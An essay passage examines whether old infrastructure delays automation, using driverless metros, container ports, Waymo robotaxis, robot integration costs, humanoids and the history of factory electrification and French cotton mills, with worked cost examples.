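The London figures probably cover new signalling, and on two lines new trains, that TfL would eventually have to buy anyway. According to a union organiser in The Independent's *TfL axes plans for driverless trains across London Underground*, the £7 billion figure from 2020 was only the extra cost of going driverless, on top of ordinary upgrades. So the table overstates what London would pay just to remove its drivers. Still, even without trains, the Piccadilly estimate is more than twice the cost of Line 4 per kilometre.

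### Was it the tunnels or the money?

The Waterloo & City line has only two stations, four platforms and five trains, so engineers have little variation to deal with. TfL still expected to lose money by converting it, despite large expected benefits for passengers, which suggests that irregularity was not the main obstacle. The ranking of the other lines does fit the irregularity explanation. TfL found a better case for the Victoria line, with its small fleet and few platforms, than for the Piccadilly, and the weakest case for the sprawling sub-surface lines.

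Unions don't explain the difference between the cities well. Paris has powerful transport unions too, and in London the government was pushing for automation partly to weaken the unions. Strikes can also stop a driverless line. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since the 1980s, but CLondoner92 notes that strikes stopped it completely in November 2023 and September 2025. This makes removing drivers less attractive to TfL, whatever condition the tunnels are in.

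Safety rules have a larger effect. Underground stations in England must have at least two trained staff on duty whenever they are open, and Bull writes that Britain currently requires platform doors for trains without staff. The door requirement makes a new system expensive, but an old one can be exempt. The Docklands railway has no platform doors because it was already running when the regulator's expectations changed.

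TfL found that driverless trains were reasonable value as part of a larger upgrade, but not where other equipment was halfway through its life. On its 2020 assumptions, the opportunity for such an upgrade would come in 2028 on the Waterloo & City, 2032 on the Piccadilly, 2036 on the Bakerloo and 2040 on the Central. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, gave the same advice in 2024, citing Paris, and said TfL should not continue the work. Andy Byford, while running TfL, had told London Assembly members that his French counterparts could not have justified the kind of retrofit London was considering, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Driverless tube trains ruled out by City Hall*.

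London is now passing up one of those chances to automate. *The Funding Challenges Preventing the Original Launch Dates for the New Tube* (CLondoner92, 2026) quotes a letter from TfL about its original plan to give four deep lines new trains and signalling in the 2020s and 2030s, with driverless running possible on three of them. The government then phased out a grant, the pandemic reduced fare income, and TfL put off the signalling. New Piccadilly trains should enter service between December 2026 and June 2027 with drivers, the old signalling and no platform doors. TfL has no plans for driverless trains on any Underground line, although a 2023 feasibility study found no insurmountable technical barrier.

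Old infrastructure can delay automation even on lines with new tunnels. The Elizabeth line opened in 2022 with platform doors and walkways in its central section, but its trains continue onto older railways with different signalling. The mayor has said that a driver is still needed to manage the changeover.

Engineers took about 20 years to get from trials of automatic trains in the early 1960s to a driverless metro in 1981. London's older lines are still not driverless 45 years later. The strong claim requires the lag at existing sites to last longer than engineers took to solve the task, and London appears to meet that test. But the Waterloo & City's poor return and the many new lines with drivers suggest that much of the lag would have happened in regular, modern tunnels too.

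### Container ports

At a container terminal, cranes lift containers off ships, vehicles carry them to a storage yard, and other cranes stack them there. Containers vary little, since they come in a few standard sizes with the same corner fittings. Automated terminals mostly use driverless vehicles and yard cranes, but people still operate many of the ship cranes, often from an office.

Most of these terminals, including the first one in Rotterdam, were new. Automated yard cranes usually run on rails that need deep foundations, and many driverless vehicles navigate by markers buried in the paving. People have to stay out of the area where the machines work, so operators often stack containers in blocks at right angles to the quay, with driverless vehicles serving one end and ordinary lorries the other. To automate a working terminal, the operator has to clear part of the yard and dig it up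 while ships keep arriving. The Port of Long Beach took about ten years and spent around $1.5 billion to merge two older terminals into one automated terminal this way.

Terminals need less rebuilding when the machines are more adaptable. In 2015 the Australian company Patrick automated its existing terminal at Port Botany in Sydney with driverless straddle carriers, tall vehicles that lift a container between their legs, carry and stack it, and need no rails. Patrick cut its dock workforce there by about half. Ports of Auckland, in New Zealand, tried the same kind of machine at its working terminal from 2016, but gave up in 2022 after repeated delays and wrote off NZ$65 million. Port Botany shows that an old layout needn't prevent automation, but Auckland's failure suggests that operators can't count on automating an existing terminal successfully.

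Removing half the workers also brings smaller gains than one might expect. A 2018 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that automated ports had operating costs 15 to 35% lower than before but were 7 to 15% less productive, so a ship that used to take 24 hours to unload would take about 26 to 28. The International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the ten largest American container ports all used some automation, such as automated gates, and that people in the industry described mixed effects on performance.

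People adapt quickly when a container arrives out of order or a lorry turns up late, but an automated yard may have to reshuffle several stacks. So part of the task is difficult for machines even in a new terminal. The owner of an old yard has good reason to wait, because automating it means closing part of it for years and might make service slower.

Unions matter more in American ports than on the metro. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in 2025 that bans fully automated equipment until 2030. The West Coast union accepted automation in its 2008 contract in exchange for other benefits, but its consent was not enough to get most terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach to automate their yards. By 2024, only three of the dozen or so terminals there had done so.

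### Robotaxis use the streets as they are

In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, and in 2020 Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. The obstacle during those 11 years was the difficulty of automating driving, since Phoenix has wide, straight roads and sunny weather, and didn't have to rebuild the roads.

Waymo has since spread quickly. In September 2026 it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, for a total of 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. In California alone, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 357,000 a week, according to official data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

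The safety record is good, although the most careful study is from Waymo itself. Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with an estimate for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury. This figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare, and the study covers only four of the cities where Waymo now operates.

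Waymo's cars did not need an equivalent of platform doors, but the company does have to prepare for each place. Before it opens a service, its staff drive the streets and build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and crossings. Waymo then tests the cars with a specialist behind the wheel and later without one, and employees ride before the public does. In Tampa, about nine months passed between Waymo's announcement in November 2025 and the first public rides. Waymo first admitted people from a waiting list, then opened the service to everyone in Tampa, San Diego and San Antonio on 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Two weeks later, it was adding a total of nearly 250 square miles, about 40% of the size of Greater London, across San Diego and four other areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

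Waymo has to do this preparation because streets are irregular, and the work takes software and staff time rather than construction. If all streets were alike, Waymo could skip most of the local mapping and testing. Some of the work can also be reused in other cities, unlike the work of rebuilding a platform, because a car that has learned to handle an odd junction in one city can apply that in the next.

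The cost per ride depends on how many people use the service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing a city costs $50 million, spread over three years. This adds about $6 to each ride at 50,000 rides a week, but $64 at 5,000. Small towns could therefore wait longer than big cities even if their streets are easier, unless preparation becomes much cheaper.

Streets also change after Waymo has mapped them. In December 2025, a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm. A small team can handle requests that come at random moments, but the power cut triggered hundreds at once. Replies took too long, cars blocked junctions, and Waymo had to suspend the service.

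The success of robotaxis is weak evidence about old places where stopping isn't safe, such as a tunnel or a half-dismantled gas boiler. A car can usually stop and let its passengers out, whereas a train that stops in a narrow tunnel leaves hundreds of people with no easy way out. Roads are also less irregular than they look, because governments have standardised signs, markings and traffic rules for human drivers.

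### Why London has no driverless taxis yet

London has older, narrower and less regular streets than Tampa. In October 2025, Waymo announced plans to offer driverless rides in London in 2026. It announced Tampa a month later, but Tampa opened first. In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (October 2026), Wolmar counted a couple of dozen test cars in the city, all with safety drivers. He had overtaken one that was stuck in a single-lane street because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way.

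Wolmar describes himself as a long-time sceptic, and one hesitant car is weak evidence of how often this happens. The legal obstacles are easier to establish. Britain does not plan to bring in its full rules for driverless services until 2027, and Uber and the British company Wayve still use licensed drivers for the rides they offer in London, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). City politicians want TfL to control permits and the number of cars. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also covers congestion, access for disabled passengers and the loss of drivers' jobs, none of which depends much on the age of the streets.

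In *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) blames infighting at TfL, a power struggle in City Hall and technical hiccups. The narrow streets may well have contributed to the technical problems. Because the delay has several causes, it isn't yet evidence for or against the idea that old streets are the problem.

### A taxi driver costs each passenger far more than a train driver

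Robotaxis also had a much stronger financial case than driverless trains. Suppose a train driver costs £60 an hour and the train carries 400 passengers. Removing the driver saves 15 pence per passenger-hour. If a taxi driver costs £20 an hour and carries one passenger half the time, removing the driver saves £40 per passenger-hour, over 250 times as much. These figures are invented, but the saving would be larger for taxis with any realistic ones.

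Driverless cars have their own costs. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, Hubbard reports, and somebody has to clean, charge and supervise the cars. But the possible savings were large enough for investors to spend billions of dollars and more than a decade on cars that could cope with unaltered streets. Nobody has had a comparable reason to develop a train that could run through a narrow Victorian or Edwardian tunnel without platform doors, walkways or staff. The length of the delay at an old site therefore depends partly on how much anyone stands to gain by designing a machine to fit it.

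## What does it cost to fit robots into an existing site?

An owner who is thinking of buying a robot has to weigh money spent now against savings spread over several years. By the usual investment rule, the robot is worth buying if

S × A > P + I

where S is the yearly net saving, P is the price of the robot and I is the integration cost. The net saving is what the robot saves in wages and mistakes, minus what the owner pays for maintenance, electricity and any remote assistance. A is the *annuity factor*, which converts a yearly sum into its value today:

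A = (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

Here n is the number of years the robot will work, and r is the yearly return the owner could earn by investing the money elsewhere. If r is 10% and n is five, A is about 3.79, so saving $1 a year, or $5 in total, is worth about $3.79 today.

### Variety costs money even when every site is easy

Integration cost has two parts. *Design work* includes choosing a gripper, laying out the robot's workspace, writing the program and showing that the result is safe. Identical sites can share it. *Local work* includes bolting down the robot, running cables, measuring the room and training the staff, and someone has to do it again at every site. If k identical sites share one design, each pays

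I = D/k + L

where D is the cost of the design work and L is the cost of the local work.

In a hypothetical example, a robot costs $100,000, the design work costs $150,000 and the local work costs $50,000. The robot saves $80,000 a year for five years, and the owner wants a 10% return.

| | One site | Each of ten identical sites |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Design work | $150,000 | $15,000 |
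| Local work | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total cost | $300,000 | $165,000 |
| Value today of the savings | $303,000 | $303,000 |
| Net gain | $3,000 | $138,000 |
| Smallest yearly saving that justifies the robot | $79,000 | $44,000 |

The robot barely pays for itself at a single site but is an excellent investment across ten identical ones. If the ten sites all differ, the owner has to pay for ten designs, and the cost returns to $300,000 per site. Variety between sites therefore nearly doubles the cost, even if the robot's job is no harder at any of them.

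Real sites are usually somewhere between identical and unique. If half of the design carries over from one site to the next, the cost is $232,500 at each of the ten sites, and the robot has to save at least $61,000 a year. Engineers also get faster with practice, so the tenth unusual site probably costs less than the first.

Change over time has a similar effect. If the product changes after two years, as phones do, and the installation becomes useless, the annuity factor drops to 1.74 and the savings are worth only $139,000. The robot would then lose money even at ten identical sites.

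An unexpected change at the site can also make a one-off design unprofitable. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration*, a 2024 work on how companies install robots, describes a site that changed between design and installation, leaving a pole in the robot's path. If a change like this adds 10% to the design work in the example, the single site goes from a gain of $3,000 to a loss of about $12,000.

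New sites also need design and local work, so the total cost of integration does not measure the extra cost of an existing site. An existing site costs more only to the extent that the owner has to alter it, stop production during the work, or pay for a design that no other site can use. A company that starts from scratch can reuse one design across many sites, as Amazon plans to do with about 40 copies of one warehouse.

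### Integration often costs more than the robot

Most factories buy robots through an *integrator*, a firm that combines arms, grippers, cameras and software into a working system for one customer. Leigh and Kraft's *Emerging Robotic Regions* cites a 2012 estimate that installing and programming a robot adds 40% to 150% to its price. But according to the work on modular systems, integration sometimes costs four to five times as much as the hardware.

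| Integration cost, as a multiple of the robot's price | Total for a $100,000 robot | Yearly saving needed (five years, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $140,000 | $37,000 |
| 1.5 | $250,000 | $66,000 |
| 4 | $500,000 | $132,000 |
| 5 | $600,000 | $158,000 |

If a worker costs $80,000 a year, a robot with the highest multiple would have to replace about two workers, perhaps by working two shifts, while a robot with the lowest multiple would have to replace less than half of one.

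The estimates are hard to compare because stacking identical boxes takes far less design work than finding loose parts in a bin. The ratio of integration cost to robot price also rises when robots get cheaper. If a robot's price falls from $100,000 to $50,000 while the integration work still costs $100,000, the ratio doubles even though the site hasn't changed. None of these figures separates old sites from new ones, so they can't show how much of the cost comes from the age of the building.

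ITIF's *A Time to Act* (2025), a report on American robotics policy, quotes two manufacturing advisers in Michigan who say that some sensor and robot projects fell in cost from about $750,000 to nearer $100,000 in three years. They put the payback time at 1.2 to 2 years for companies with 150 to 200 employees, and two to five years for those with 200 to 500. The smaller companies may recover their money sooner because they only take on projects with an obvious return. In the hypothetical example, the payback time is 3.75 years for one site and just over two years for each of ten identical sites, so an owner who requires payback within two years would reject both.

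### Small firms rarely have robots

If integration is a large fixed cost, small firms should have few robots, because they have less work to spread it over. *The Robots Nobody Bought*, an essay on American government statistics, argues that they do. It cites a 2023 federal survey in which 1.3% of firms used robots in production, while 32% used specialised software. Daily Sabah's *EU data 7 percent of enterprises used robots last year* (2019) reports a similar pattern in figures from the EU's statistics office.

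| Group | All | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms, 2023 survey | 1.3% | 0.8% (1–4 employees) | 21.5% (25,000 or more) |
| American manufacturing plants, 2022 | 6.4% | 1.6% (up to 5 workers) | 41% (1,000 or more) |
| EU firms with at least 10 employees, 2018 | 7% | 5% (10–49) | 25% (250 or more) |

An earlier American survey, for 2016 to 2018, also found that larger firms were more likely to use robots. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services* reports that 1.2% of firms with one to four employees made some use of robots, compared with 5% of firms with 50 to 99. The later figure of 0.8% for the smallest firms doesn't necessarily mean that robots became rarer, because the later survey also let firms answer that robots did not apply to their business.

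These percentages may exaggerate the gap, since a plant counts as having robots even if it has only one. Suppose that every group of five workers, in a plant of any size, had a 1.6% chance of working with a robot. A plant with 1,000 workers contains 200 such groups, so it would have a 96% chance of having at least one robot. The real figure is 41%. Robots tend to cluster, so the calculation is crude, but it shows that the gap between small and large plants could exist even if small plants had as many robots per worker as large ones.

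Spending is a better measure. According to the essay, American manufacturers spent $3.9 billion on robotic equipment in one year, and plants with 100 to 500 workers accounted for $1.4 billion (36%). Plants of that size probably employ a similar share of manufacturing workers, so their spending per worker seems about average. The Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* describes the plant data as experimental and warns that some of it may not meet the bureau's quality standards.

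Among firms that consider robots relevant to their work, about 19% of the smallest use them, against 79% of the largest. For software, the figures are 78% and 92%. The essay's explanation is that a firm can install software anywhere but has to fit a robot to a particular room. The figures for the largest firms come from small samples, but the gap is wide enough that a fairly large error would not close it.

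Low savings could also explain much of this gap. A four-person workshop may have only a few hours of repetitive work a week. Even with free integration, a $100,000 robot has to save about $26,000 a year to be worth buying, and the workshop may not have enough work for that. Small firms also tend to make many products in small batches, so they have to reprogram the robot for each product, and many have nobody who can run one. MIT roboticist Julie Shah has said that the cost and skills integration requires keep smaller firms from adopting robots designed to work beside people, according to MIT Sloan.

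MIT researchers visited 34 manufacturers with up to 500 employees in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona. Lincoln Daily News' *The robot apocalypse is hard to find in America's small and mid-sized* reports that only one had bought robots in large numbers in the previous five years. It was an Ohio company that a Japanese multinational had taken over and given money to automate. One case proves little, but the new owner's money apparently made the difference, which suggests that the premises had not been the main obstacle.

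*Disparities in robot adoption among U.S. manufacturers*, a study of survey answers from 428 plants, found that the early adopters were mainly large plants in the car industry, but that robots were spreading to small and medium-sized plants. So the surveys fit the idea of a large fixed cost, but they provide little evidence about old buildings, because a small firm in a new industrial unit would face most of the same problems.

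### A shared system makes far more work worth automating

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated how much a fixed design cost can hold back automation that needs hardly any physical fitting. They identified 420 tasks in the American economy that computer vision (software that interprets images) might take over, such as inspecting products for faults. For each task, they used the same kind of rule as above to compare the cost of building and running a system as accurate as the workers with the cost of paying those workers. They assumed that each system would last five years and used a 5% discount rate.

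Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that did this would save about $14,000 a year. Over five years, the savings have a present value of about $64,000, counting the first year's in full as the study does. The study puts the engineering work at $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance, which comes to almost $2.9 million calculated the same way. About 45 such bakeries would have to share the system to cover the engineering, not counting training data or computing.

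Svanberg and colleagues found that, across the whole economy, firms building their own systems would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of the work, measured by the wages paid for it. The share rose to 49% for a "bare-bones" system with free data, free computing and a small engineering team. It rose further, to 88%, when they kept the full cost but let one system serve every firm in the country that does the same task.

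*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later and more detailed model from the same group, lets each firm choose how much of a task to automate, instead of all or nothing. Firms that build their own systems would automate about 11% of the work, mostly by having software do part of a task and people do the rest. The figure would be 96.7% if all firms in the same narrow industry shared a system, and 99.6% if the whole economy did.

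The two models define and measure the tasks differently, so the drop from 23% to 11% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. The newer model also doesn't show how AI has changed engineering costs, because Li and colleagues took those costs from the earlier study, which had taken them from a single project for predicting time series. They could easily be too high by now. But when Svanberg and colleagues tested their assumptions, including by cutting engineering costs to a fifth of the original figure, no single change raised the share above 33%.

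Both models also assume that a shared system would work at every firm that does the task. Svanberg and colleagues doubt this themselves, noting that software for finding broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images. For robots, the equivalent question is whether what a system learns in one building works in the next. If it does, even sites that look quite different can share the cost of the design work, and k in the formula becomes large.

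Li and colleagues find that the last few percentage points of accuracy cost far more than the first ones, so it is often cheapest to automate only partly. This probably applies to old sites too. A hospital with one awkward wing could use robots to carry linen everywhere else and keep a porter for that wing. It would lose part of the saving but avoid the most expensive design work.

### Altering the building

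Owners can alter a building to suit robots that can't cope with it as it is. The hospital HOCH Health Ostschweiz in St. Gallen, Switzerland, uses 30 driverless vehicles to move laundry, food, equipment and waste. *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots* (Quirke, 2026) reports that the vehicles' software works with a control system from the lift maker Schindler that coordinates the vehicles and the lifts. The hospital plans to have 50 vehicles by the time it finishes renovating in 2027.

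This project is only partly a retrofit, despite the article's title. The hospital added the vehicles to its plans while it was constructing a new building, so it could make some of the changes before the walls were finished. It is now extending the use of the vehicles to the rest of the site. The article doesn't give the cost.

Once a lift is connected, every robot added later can use it, so large sites have an advantage here as well. If altering a hospital's lifts and doors cost $600,000 (an invented figure), the cost per robot would be $12,000 for a fleet of 50 but $200,000 for a fleet of three. For a small care home with the same kind of lift, the work might never be worthwhile.

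Common standards can reduce the design work. If ten companies make delivery robots and eight make lifts, engineers may need a separate connection for each of the 80 combinations. A standard cuts this to 18 pieces of work, because each company only has to make its own product comply. Singapore published a technical reference in 2021 for exchanging data between robots, lifts and automatic doors. Japan's economy ministry has promoted "robot-friendly" buildings, and an industry association founded there in 2022 has issued standards for connecting robots to lifts and security doors.

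Standards like these help most with new buildings, and with existing ones whose lifts already have electronic controls. A technician may have to install an adapter or a new controller on site before an old lift can receive a robot's request. A data standard also can't remove a step in the corridor or widen a door that is five centimetres too narrow. In the example, standards let the whole industry share some of the $150,000 cost of design work, but most of the $50,000 of local work remains.

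### Adding controls to old machines

Owners of old machines can similarly either replace them or add controls to them. *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware* (O'Shei, 2026) describes kits from the American company Bedrock Robotics that make contractors' existing diesel excavators autonomous by adding sensors and electronic controls. Bedrock has raised $600 million to expand, and its customers include Haydon, a contractor that uses the system in Texas to dig trenches and move large amounts of earth. Bedrock's chief executive, Boris Sofman, wants at least 100 autonomous machines in commercial use by 2027.

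O'Shei expects kits to spread faster than purpose-built machines for the rest of the decade, because contractors can keep their existing fleets and their mechanics already know how to repair the hydraulics. The forecast is plausible but uncertain, and Sofman's 100 machines are only a target. Contractors will also want to know how the sensors hold up after a year of mud and vibration.

The development cost per excavator depends on how many kits Bedrock sells. If it spent the whole $600 million on development, that cost would be $6 million per excavator with 100 kits sold and $30,000 with 20,000. Investors are presumably willing to pay because manufacturers build excavators in large series, so a kit for one popular model fits thousands of machines. The software, not the installer, has to deal with differences in the ground between sites.

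Excavators are therefore legacy objects that are regular. A row of identical weaving machines from the 1970s would also suit a kit, if there were enough of them to pay for the design. A one-off machine built by a factory's own fitters in 1962 would not, because its owner would be the only customer. Kits also work best where the machine already does the physical work and a person only steers it. An excavator has a powerful arm and needs somebody to pull the levers, whereas a manual workbench has no controls for a kit to operate.

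### Buying a humanoid

Humanoid robots are supposed to work in a site without alterations. Factories have doors, stairs, shelves and tools made for people, so a robot with roughly human size and reach should be able to use them as they are. Garg (2026), writing on behalf of Siemens, which sells factory software, argues in *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* that humanoids, together with detailed computer models of the plant, let manufacturers modernise existing factories without costly changes to the infrastructure or major disruption.

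The argument makes economic sense even if humanoids are slower than conventional robots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a humanoid costs $100,000, needs no design work and the same $50,000 of local work, but does half as much as a conventional robot. The total cost is $150,000, and the savings of $40,000 a year are worth $152,000 today. At a single unusual site, the humanoid's gain of about $2,000 is close to the conventional robot's $3,000 in the earlier example. At ten identical sites, the conventional robot is a much better investment, with a gain of $138,000 per site. If the price of the humanoid fell to $50,000, its gain would be $52,000 at every site, however much the sites differed.

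Humanoids should be most attractive where workplaces vary, but most early deployments have been in uniform settings. In 2025 one of Figure's earlier humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia. Both were existing sites, which supports the claim that a humanoid can enter one without major rebuilding. But the jobs were narrow and repetitive, with parts and crates arriving in known places, and a conventional arm could have done them. CATL's humanoids also handle little variation, since the battery packs they connect are nearly identical.

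Companies may simply be starting with the easiest jobs, as is normal with a new type of machine. But these deployments provide little evidence that humanoids can let the owner of an irregular site avoid paying for design work. Someone still has to choose the task, record demonstrations, connect the robot to the factory's software and decide what happens when it drops something.

Safety adds to the cost. An ordinary robot arm can stop when someone cuts the power, but a robot on two legs may fall over, possibly onto a person. Early Digit installations kept people out of the robot's work area, an arrangement that takes up floor space and changes the site. On a level factory floor, wheels are usually cheaper and more stable than legs, and many robots that companies describe as humanoids have wheels. But in a building with steps, the owner would have to pay for a ramp or a lift for a wheeled robot.

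### AI and the cost of design work

AI could reduce design work by helping engineers write programs and plan layouts, and by replacing some of the programs with a model that learns from demonstrations. For a new connector, He and colleagues had to recalibrate their conventional robot, but a robot using a learned model might need only another set of demonstrations, which a worker could record without knowing how to program.

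*Models Matter*, a November 2026 study, gives an idea of the possible savings. It used a learned system for tasks in which the robot has to control its contact with an object. The researchers started with a robot that cost $30,000 in 2022, including its gripper and controller, and added a third for mountings, safety documents and consumables. They estimated that the whole system would cost about $60,000. To recover that cost over five years at a 10% annual rate, the system would have to save only about $16,000 a year, or roughly 13 hours of work a week at $25 an hour.

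This figure is an estimate for a minimal installation, not what a factory actually paid. The researchers note that industrial installations usually also need cameras, special tools and a purpose-built workspace, none of which their system required. A factory with a harder task or stricter safety rules would pay more. The study therefore shows how cheap integration could become for suitable tasks, but not how much companies were saving in 2026.

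*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of robot models trained on broad data, lists cost and integration as conditions that industrial robots still have to meet. It describes the high price of complete systems as a barrier to wider use, and cites complaints that there are no widely accepted standards for integrating new research into industrial systems. Even a model that can handle a new part still has to exchange signals with older equipment, such as a conveyor.

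Better evidence would come from integrators' records of how many hours they spent on similar installations before and after they began to use AI. No such comparison seems to have been published. It would need to cover old sites specifically, since AI might reduce the hours only at new ones.

If AI does make design work cheaper, irregular sites will gain most. Suppose it cuts the $150,000 design cost in the example by 80%. The total cost at a one-off site falls from $300,000 to $180,000, while the cost at each of ten identical sites falls only from $165,000 to $153,000. The extra cost of a one-off site therefore falls from $135,000 to $27,000.

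The cost of local work will probably fall more slowly, because electricians and fitters have to do it in the building. If an old building needed $100,000 of local work instead of $50,000, perhaps for a stronger floor and a new power supply, the one-off robot would cost $230,000 even with the cheaper design. It would have to save about $61,000 a year, compared with $47,000 in a building where the floor and power supply were good enough.

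## Did old buildings and equipment delay earlier machines?

American factory owners in the 1890s faced a choice similar to that of someone who wants to use a robot in an old building today. They could attach an electric motor to their existing equipment, or spend far more to rearrange the factory around the motor. Most took the cheaper option first, and electricity took decades to make factories much more productive.

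### Electric motors in factories built for steam

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes steam-powered factories in which one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room.

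Manufacturers first drove machinery with electric motors in about 1883. The earliest buyers replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s, some factories used *group drive*, in which each cluster of machines had a short shaft and its own motor. The last stage was *unit drive*, with a motor on every machine and no shafts.

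The first two stages saved little money. Devine reports that group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of coal, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs. The larger benefits came from changing the factory. Without shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put skylights in the roof.

Old mills could not take full advantage of putting an electric motor on each machine. The economic historian Paul David popularized this argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). According to History News Network's account of it, steam-powered factories had been built with many floors around a central engine. Adding motors did not remove the stairs, columns or low ceilings, and materials still had to travel between floors. David argued that many owners waited because their old plants still worked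 well enough that replacing them wasn't profitable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old mill costs $100,000 a year to run, while a new electric one would cost $300,000 to build and $80,000 a year to run. Over 30 years at a 10% return, saving $20,000 a year is worth about $189,000 today, which is less than the cost of building the new mill, so the owner keeps the old one. But if the owner needs a second mill anyway, and an electric one costs no more to build than a steam-powered one, the electric one makes sense.

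Devine's figures suggest that electricity spread mostly in this second way. The fourth column below follows from the second and third.

| Year | Power for driving machinery (million horsepower) | Electric share | All other power (million horsepower) | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | Under 5% | Over 9.4 | 15% |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 25% | 13.9 | 14% |
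| 1919 | 29.4 | 53% | 13.8 | 12% |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 9.5 | 72% |

American factories had about as much non-electric power in 1929 as in 1899. Electric motors dominated by 1929 because total power had more than quadrupled. These are net figures, so they don't show how long individual steam engines lasted. The electric share also overstates how many machines had changed over, because unit drive needs five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. But the pattern fits Devine's remark that few manufacturers were willing to write off installed equipment early. One shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

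Machine design and a shortage of cheap power also contributed to the delay. In 1901 most machine tools still had pulleys for belts and no place to mount a motor, and a 1928 textbook describes built-in motors as only a trend. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, which small firms often couldn't afford to do. By 1919 electric utilities supplied the power for 57% of motor capacity, partly because of large steam turbines.

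Even new factories lacked unit drive in the 1890s. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company designed a plant with six wings, which would have been awkward to power from one central shaft, but the plant used group drive. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, and it became the most common method in the late 1910s and the 1920s. Old factories can therefore account for at most about 20 years of the general delay, and machine design and power supply must explain some of those years.

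The jump in productivity in the 1920s is also not conclusive evidence that old buildings had delayed earlier machines. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links the jump to factories organised around electricity, but does not treat technology as the whole explanation. Wages rose sharply after the First World War, when immigration fell, so manufacturers had a new reason to save labour whether their buildings were old or new.

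Some old buildings did benefit. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so his figures may be optimistic. But the US Government Printing Office found room for 40 more presses without enlarging its building. An old factory could apparently get part of the gain by rearranging its machines, but needed a new building for the rest.

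### French cotton mills had to invent their own buildings

The first mechanised cotton mills had the opposite problem. They were new buildings, but nobody knew how to design them.

British inventors developed the main spinning machines in the 1760s and 1770s. Until then, people had spun cotton at home, one thread at a time. The new machines spun many threads at once and usually needed water power, so the work moved into mills. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020) list the resulting design problems in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*. Mill owners had to carry power to every floor, keep vibration from shaking the walls apart, let in enough daylight and limit the risk of fire from cotton dust. They also had to arrange the machines so that cotton moved steadily from one step to the next.

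Juhász and colleagues compared surveys of French mills from 1806 and about 1840. They report an 82% rise in output per worker, measured as a difference in logarithms, which means the typical mill's output per worker more than doubled, even though the mills in the first survey had already mechanised. Most of the gain came from the disappearance of very unproductive mills. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th, and by about 1840 that ratio had fallen to 3.2.

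Floor plans survive for 59 mills. Those that opened before 1820 had up to seven storeys and ranged from long and thin to square. Later mills mostly had about three storeys and were roughly twice as long as they were wide. Builders seem to have tried different designs and then settled on what worked, though the records probably over-represent large and successful mills.

Owners could retrain workers or repair a machine, but a badly shaped building was expensive to correct. Only 5% of the cotton mills in the first survey survived to 1840, compared with 11.8% of paper mills and 37.7% of metalworks. To check whether later firms had reused the buildings, Juhász and colleagues looked at places that started with only one plant in the industry. In 1840, the industry was still present in 13% of these places for cotton, 24.6% for paper and 52.5% for metal. The paper survey dates from 1794, so paper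 mills had to last longer to count as survivors.

Paper and metal producers also adopted new technology in these decades, but they could fit it into existing plants. A paper mill that bought a machine for forming continuous sheets typically rebuilt the sections around it and kept its other buildings. Output per worker rose in both the more and the less productive paper mills and metalworks, and the least productive ones did not disappear to the same extent. An existing site therefore need not cause much delay if the new machine replaces only one step.

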